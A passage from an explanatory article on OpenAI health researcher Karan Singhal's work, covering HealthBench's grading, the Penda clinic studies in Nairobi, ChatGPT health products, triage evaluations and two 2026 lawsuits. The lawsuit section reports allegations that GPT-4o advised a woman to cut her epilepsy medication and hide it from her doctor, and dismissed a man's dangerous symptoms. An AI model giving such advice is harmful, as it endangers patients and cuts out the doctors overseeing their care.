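OpenAI tested its grader by comparing its decisions with those of physicians on the same answers. Singhal says the grader did better than the average physician. Physicians often disagree with each other, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed that disagreement and left 81.8% of the variation unexplained after accounting for factors such as which physician was judging and which criterion was being judged. In 94.1% of cases exactly two physicians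 had judged the answer, so most disagreements were one against one, with no majority for a grader to match.

The grader is also an OpenAI model scoring OpenAI models. A Chinese benchmark, *ClinConsensus* (2026), instead uses two graders, one of them a smaller model trained under physicians' supervision. Outsiders can at least check HealthBench, which they could not do with Med-PaLM. OpenAI published the data and code. Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests from the UK government, includes a version of *HealthBench* that lets anyone run the full benchmark, its two subsets and the test of the grader.

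Early reactions were mostly favourable. Ethan Goh of Stanford told Fierce Healthcare that the older exam benchmarks were saturated and that HealthBench helped fill the gap "somewhat". Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said it complements Stanford's benchmark, MedHELM, because HealthBench focuses on situations outside health systems.

*GAPS* (2025), a later paper that presents a competing benchmark, objects in more detail that nobody explains why one criterion is worth more than another or ties the criteria to ranked medical evidence. The choice of points affects the scores. In the invented example, making the aspirin criterion worth −3 instead of −9 would raise the bad answer's score from 44% to 68%. Singhal's case for relying on hundreds of physicians partly answers the objection, since no single person's priorities decide the result, but it doesn't explain the individual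 weights.

*Beyond the Rubric* (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. Global health is HealthBench's largest theme, yet some answers lost points for citing Indian law or prices because the criteria were based on American legal protections or costs in dollars. The researchers still found HealthBench valuable and recommended adding local checks rather than replacing it. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench for Japan, with clinicians reviewing the adapted version.

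OpenAI has responded mainly by collecting more judgments from physicians. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses by June 2026, and their comments become new criteria. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor to HealthBench, uses real conversations with clinicians.

OpenAI also announced that its latest models outperformed doctors on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors don't normally write chatbot answers, and grading with a long checklist favours thorough answers, so the result doesn't show that the models are better at caring for patients.

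### The Penda study

For its next paper, the team tested a model during real patient visits. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and just outside Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. In 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run in the background.

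Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the new version in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. When a clinician completes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and details of what Penda's clinics can offer. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a warning they must acknowledge before continuing, although they can keep their original decision.

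Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a clinical officer who thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. She got a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025, and the main analysis starts on 1 March. The analysis included 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 49 without. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, though its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

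| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

The reductions are relative. Together with the last column, they imply that the panel found a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with about 35% without it, and a treatment error in about 49%, compared with about 57%.

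The reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones. At the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors, scoring 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Ratings by GPT-4.1, given the same forms, showed a larger drop in treatment errors, 21.5%. Korom and colleagues caution that GPT-4.1 might have rated the results too favorably because another LLM had already advised the clinicians on their notes.

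Managers also had to do a lot to get clinicians to act on the software's warnings. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could easily be chance, and clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to about 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group, where the software ran silently. Visits with the tool also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0.

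Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. Patients' reports can also mislead. Those whose clinician had given them inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

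Penda's safety reports included no case where the tool's advice caused harm. They did include a death in each group after the software had raised red warnings. The clinician in the comparison group could not see the warnings, and in the AI group they were not reliably visible early in the rollout. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Did patients do better?

In 2026 the podcast The Cognitive Revolution introduced the study as the first randomized trial of AI copilots for physicians and said that patients' outcomes had improved significantly. The description of the trial is nearly right, but the clinicians Penda randomized were clinical officers rather than physicians, and the paper describes the work as a quality improvement study. The claim about outcomes is wrong, because the improvement was in physicians' ratings of the notes. Singhal's own phrase in the episode,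 better "diagnosis and treatment outcomes", is easy to misread in the same way.

That March, before the Penda results were out, the global health nonprofit PATH (2025) announced a separate trial to answer the question about patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for AI Consult, but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

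The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care and death. It was slightly more common in the AI group (2.2% of patients) than in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reports the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease in treatment failures".

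Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an estimated range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. As in the earlier study, reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had AI Consult. But the trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure, which suggests that better-rated notes don't always mean different care.

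The trial might have missed a real effect for several reasons. It had no campaign to get clinicians to use the tool, and they fully followed only 19.5% of the red alerts that experts reviewed, although the experts considered about 92% of those alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. It also began four days after the earlier rollout ended, at almost the same clinics, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already used AI Consult and learned from it. Most importantly, treatment failure was rare, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the rate, from 2% to 1%. Co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a smaller but still meaningful benefit.

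## Health products, a wider role and lawsuits over medical advice, 2026

By September 2026, Singhal was leading two teams at OpenAI, Health AI and AGI Benefits. His Foresight Institute profile lists three aims for them: improving human health, making models good for people in general and over the long run, and extending the practical benefits of AI to other fields. The last two presumably describe AGI Benefits. He is also interested in how to speed up society's defences against advanced AI relative to the risks. The profile lists no projects or results for AGI Benefits.

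OpenAI's health researchers work on every stage of model training and belong to a larger organization called Personal AGI, according to the company's job advert *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Health*. Fierce Healthcare introduced Singhal in mid-2026 as head of "Health AI and Artificial General Intelligence", a title that could be misread to mean he is responsible for building AGI. New hires are also expected to help establish that AI improves "real health outcomes", according to the advert, which neither the Penda study nor the trial that followed it could show.

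On the business side, Nate Gross leads healthcare strategy and Ashley Alexander leads health products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). Singhal works in research, so his teams' work reaches the public mainly through the models inside those products. Early in 2026, Time put him on its TIME100 Health list of influential people in the field, according to The Cognitive Revolution, which interviewed him that February.

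### The products

| 2026 | Release | Intended users | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | ChatGPT Health | Consumers, from a waitlist | Connects medical records and health apps to a separate part of ChatGPT |
| 8 January | ChatGPT for Healthcare | Hospitals and health systems | Finds medical evidence and guidelines, and supports compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law |
| April | ChatGPT for Clinicians | Individual physicians, nurse practitioners and pharmacists | A free tool for clinical work |
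| 23 July | Health in ChatGPT | Adults in the US | Uses connected health data in any conversation |
| 16 November | Update to ChatGPT for Healthcare | Health systems | Adds agents that operate other software |

ChatGPT for Healthcare began with eight US institutions and ran on GPT-5.2 models. According to AJMC (2026), OpenAI had developed these models partly by evaluating them in real use. Singhal told The Cognitive Revolution that physicians had tried to make the product fail in nine rounds of testing over six months.

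In April OpenAI also released HealthBench Professional, which tests models on difficult tasks from clinical work. OpenAI now uses it to compare new models, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that every version of GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on it. The higher scores show progress by OpenAI's own definition of a good answer.

None of these products uses a separate medical model like Med-PaLM. In October, *OpenAI健康板块负责人：AI医疗健康的上限和下限*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), discussed an interview in which Singhal explained why. OpenAI adds medical data, some of it produced with physicians, at each stage of training a general model. He thinks this combines the advantages of general and specialized models, because a smaller model trained only for medicine would soon fall behind the best general ones. Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-4-base performed almost equally well, which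 supports his view.

In September, OpenAI let clinicians query patients' charts from inside ChatGPT for Healthcare, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). In November, it released agents that can click, type and move between programs. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives the example of an MRI scan that needs an insurer's approval. Staff would normally look up the relevant facts in the patient's record and retype them into the insurer's website, but the agent can do both. Health systems can require a person's approval for particular steps and keep a log of what the agent did.

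CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge are working with OpenAI to test computer-use agents (Landi, 2026). The headline of *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026) mentions 99% on clinical safety benchmarks. Even if that rate held in real clinics, an agent handling thousands of requests a day would still make dozens of mistakes.

### Free, unlimited and without advertising?

In his February interview, Singhal said OpenAI had made ChatGPT Health free and was offering "a reasoning model for free without rate limits to all users". He also said that advertising wasn't coming to the health product and that OpenAI had no plans for it "right now". By the end of the year, some of these statements had held up better than others.

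The product is free, but most people had to wait for it. Business Insider found that it still had a waitlist in June, more than five months after launch. The general release in July covered only the US.

The offer of an unlimited reasoning model seems to have lapsed. Since July, free users have had GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for quick replies, while paying users get GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its strongest model for health. OpenAI described free access to GPT-5.5 Instant as "subject to limits" in its June post, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. It also reported that the model performed about as well on its hardest health evaluations as OpenAI's reasoning models did at the time, so free users may have lost less than the change of model suggests.

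OpenAI made a narrower commitment on advertising in the July announcement. It will not use connected medical records, Apple Health data or conversations that draw on them to target ads. This does not rule out untargeted ads beside a health conversation, or targeting based on health questions asked without any connected data.

OpenAI also changed its privacy design to rely more on users' permission and less on keeping health data separate. Singhal had said in February that health information would not "bleed into" a user's other conversations. But OpenAI found that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the health section, so in July it let ChatGPT use connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission. ChatGPT asks each time by default, but users can choose to always allow it.

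### Alignment and character

Singhal argued in February that as models learn more about a patient and can take more actions, the most important thing in the long run will be whether they are the kind of model that would do the right thing. The new agents make this argument more pressing, because an agent working in a hospital's records will encounter situations that physicians did not foresee, even if they have written criteria for thousands of conversations.

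Singhal's approach to oversight involves both improving experts' judgments ("rater scaling") and training models to hold chosen values ("value oversight"). He says value oversight now includes the written specifications and "constitutions" that AI developers train their models to follow. He cites system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, as evidence that models have become much better at following these documents. The reports mostly contain the developers' own tests.

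His team's newer work is on training a model's character, or persona. Singhal wants to do this "surgically", keeping the good parts of a persona and removing the rest. For example, he would like a model to be open about its uncertainty without becoming too cautious to help when doctors disagree.

Developers train a model's character because good behaviour may carry over to situations absent from training. Singhal says he has been pleasantly surprised by how much it does. With earlier LLMs, such as Med-PaLM, he says a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to produce a generally helpful assistant. Nobody knew whether the same would hold for reasoning models, which developers train heavily by trial and error, rewarding them for solving problems. He thinks it does hold for large models but held less well for small ones. If so, cheap experiments on small models may understate the effect, and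 researchers outside the largest companies will find it hard to check.

He does not think the problem is solved. He says failures have been falling quickly from one model to the next, but models are becoming more capable and people are using them in more places, and he can't predict how the two trends will balance. If a new model fails a third as often as the last one but people give it six times as many tasks, the number of failures doubles.

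His later public statements have mostly been about medicine. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants your medical records* reports that when Alexander told reporters in July that OpenAI's models could reason at "better than clinician level", Singhal said he would "temper" that, although "individual studies" pointed that way. His correction was useful because the studies he had in mind probably compare written answers.

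In the October interview he described AI as a safety net for patients and doctors that stays in the background and does not replace the doctor. He also wants it to become a "proactive" assistant that helps with the chores around an appointment. He said five doctors may give eight answers to the same question, which is why his team pays particular attention to cases where experts disagree. 钛媒体 also reports him saying that the Penda work had detected overuse of antibiotics, but the later trial at Penda found no clear improvement in prescribing.

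When asked whether AI could make a medical discovery as surprising as AlphaGo's "move 37" in the game of Go, Singhal said it was very early. He gave the example of a model that uses ten years of one person's health records to make a prediction that once seemed impossible.

### How good is the advice?

OpenAI's most quoted figure, from June, is a 71% fall over two months in the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factual problem. The measurement covers real use, with billions of health messages a week, which no outside researcher can match. But OpenAI gives only the relative change, which could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. At this scale, either would leave a great many bad answers. OpenAI's own software flagged the problems, so the figure also leaves out any errors the software can't recognize.

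OpenAI also had physicians write answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. In a comparison of 3,500 responses, a separate panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher and found that they missed fewer warning signs. The comparison has the same weakness as earlier ones that used doctors' written answers.

Outside researchers have concentrated on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the person needs. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the best-known test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They wrote 60 short cases and varied each one in 16 ways, for instance by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels,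 from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to four emergency cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of those 33 errors, 28 were about asthma. In one case, a man had used his inhaler four times without relief. The response identified a rise in his carbon dioxide as an early sign that he wasn't breathing well enough, but added that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health never recommended too little care in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. It recommended too much care in 65% of the cases that people could have managed at home, though it never sent them to an emergency department.

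The "Help is available" banner for people with suicidal thoughts was also erratic. It appeared in all 16 responses when a patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when Ramaswamy and colleagues added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the 52% figure. The original prompt had required a letter as the answer and banned follow-up questions, so they gave the same cases to six other models in several formats. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' responses to the four emergency cases under-triaged the patient. When the models could answer in their own words, the rate was 50%, but every response counted as an error advised seeing a doctor the same day. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because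 it was not available in their region.

They also point out that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in its plain version, before any variations. That comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because it got the symptoms-only asthma case wrong in 15 of 16 versions, and the plain version happened to be the exception.

So 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies in general, but the asthma failure looks real. The other models made eight errors with the original prompt, all of them also on the symptoms-only asthma case.

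A more recent test suggests improvement. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the high-risk cases, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT's figure is based on only 50 high-risk responses, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

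| Test | System | Urgent cases under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, asthma and ketoacidosis | ChatGPT Health | 33 of 64 (52%) |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, textbook emergencies | ChatGPT Health | 0 of 128 |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, original prompt | Six other models | 8 of 48 (17%) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues, free-text answers | Six other models | 50% |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage*, breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

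The tests used different cases and scoring, so the fall from 52% to 8% is not a measure of progress.

Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot bad answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. Consistency has also been a problem. After a journalist found flaws in ChatGPT's analysis of Apple Health data in January, OpenAI said it was working to make the responses more consistent, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Apple Health Integration Flaws Exposed in New Report* (2026). HealthBench's worst-of-N score is designed to expose such inconsistency.

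Most of these tests also give the model all the facts in one message. *CARE-Bench* (2026) argues that one-message tests can't show whether a chatbot changes its advice as a patient reveals more. Singhal told Business Insider that getting models to ask for missing information, as a doctor would, is a top priority for his team.

### The lawsuits

The first of two 2026 lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice centres on long conversations. On 22 July Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026), Winters alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and swings in blood pressure as "not something dangerous" and told him he would need eight to ten more episodes before they became a serious concern. He says he delayed treatment for about six weeks.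 In July 2025 he collapsed with a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, and nearly died.

His claims include negligence and practising medicine without a licence. Besides damages, he wants the court to halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors verify that it is safe. OpenAI launched it across the US the next day. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenAI推ChatGPT健康功能 全美用戶開放*, the company stressed that it had since upgraded its models.

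In the second suit, from October, the parents of an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy allege that GPT-4o guided their daughter through reducing her medication and advised her to hide the change from her doctor, 钛媒体 reports. She died in February 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, also reports the family's claim that the advice led to her death. A court would have to decide what was in the model's replies and, because epilepsy can be fatal even with treatment, whether they caused her death.

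OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after she died. Business Insider reported that the company had denied liability and wrongdoing in earlier suits over the model's advice. Both complaints concern GPT-4o, so improvements in later models don't address them. OpenAI's own HealthBench figures may be awkward for the company, because they show that GPT-4o made far more errors on urgent cases than GPT-5, yet OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for about six months after GPT-5 came out.

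Singhal does not appear to be a defendant in either case. SiliconANGLE lists OpenAI and Altman as the defendants in the Winters suit. 钛媒体 names only OpenAI as a defendant in the epilepsy suit, though its article is largely about Singhal. Both suits appear to be pending, with no reported ruling on whether the advice caused the harm.
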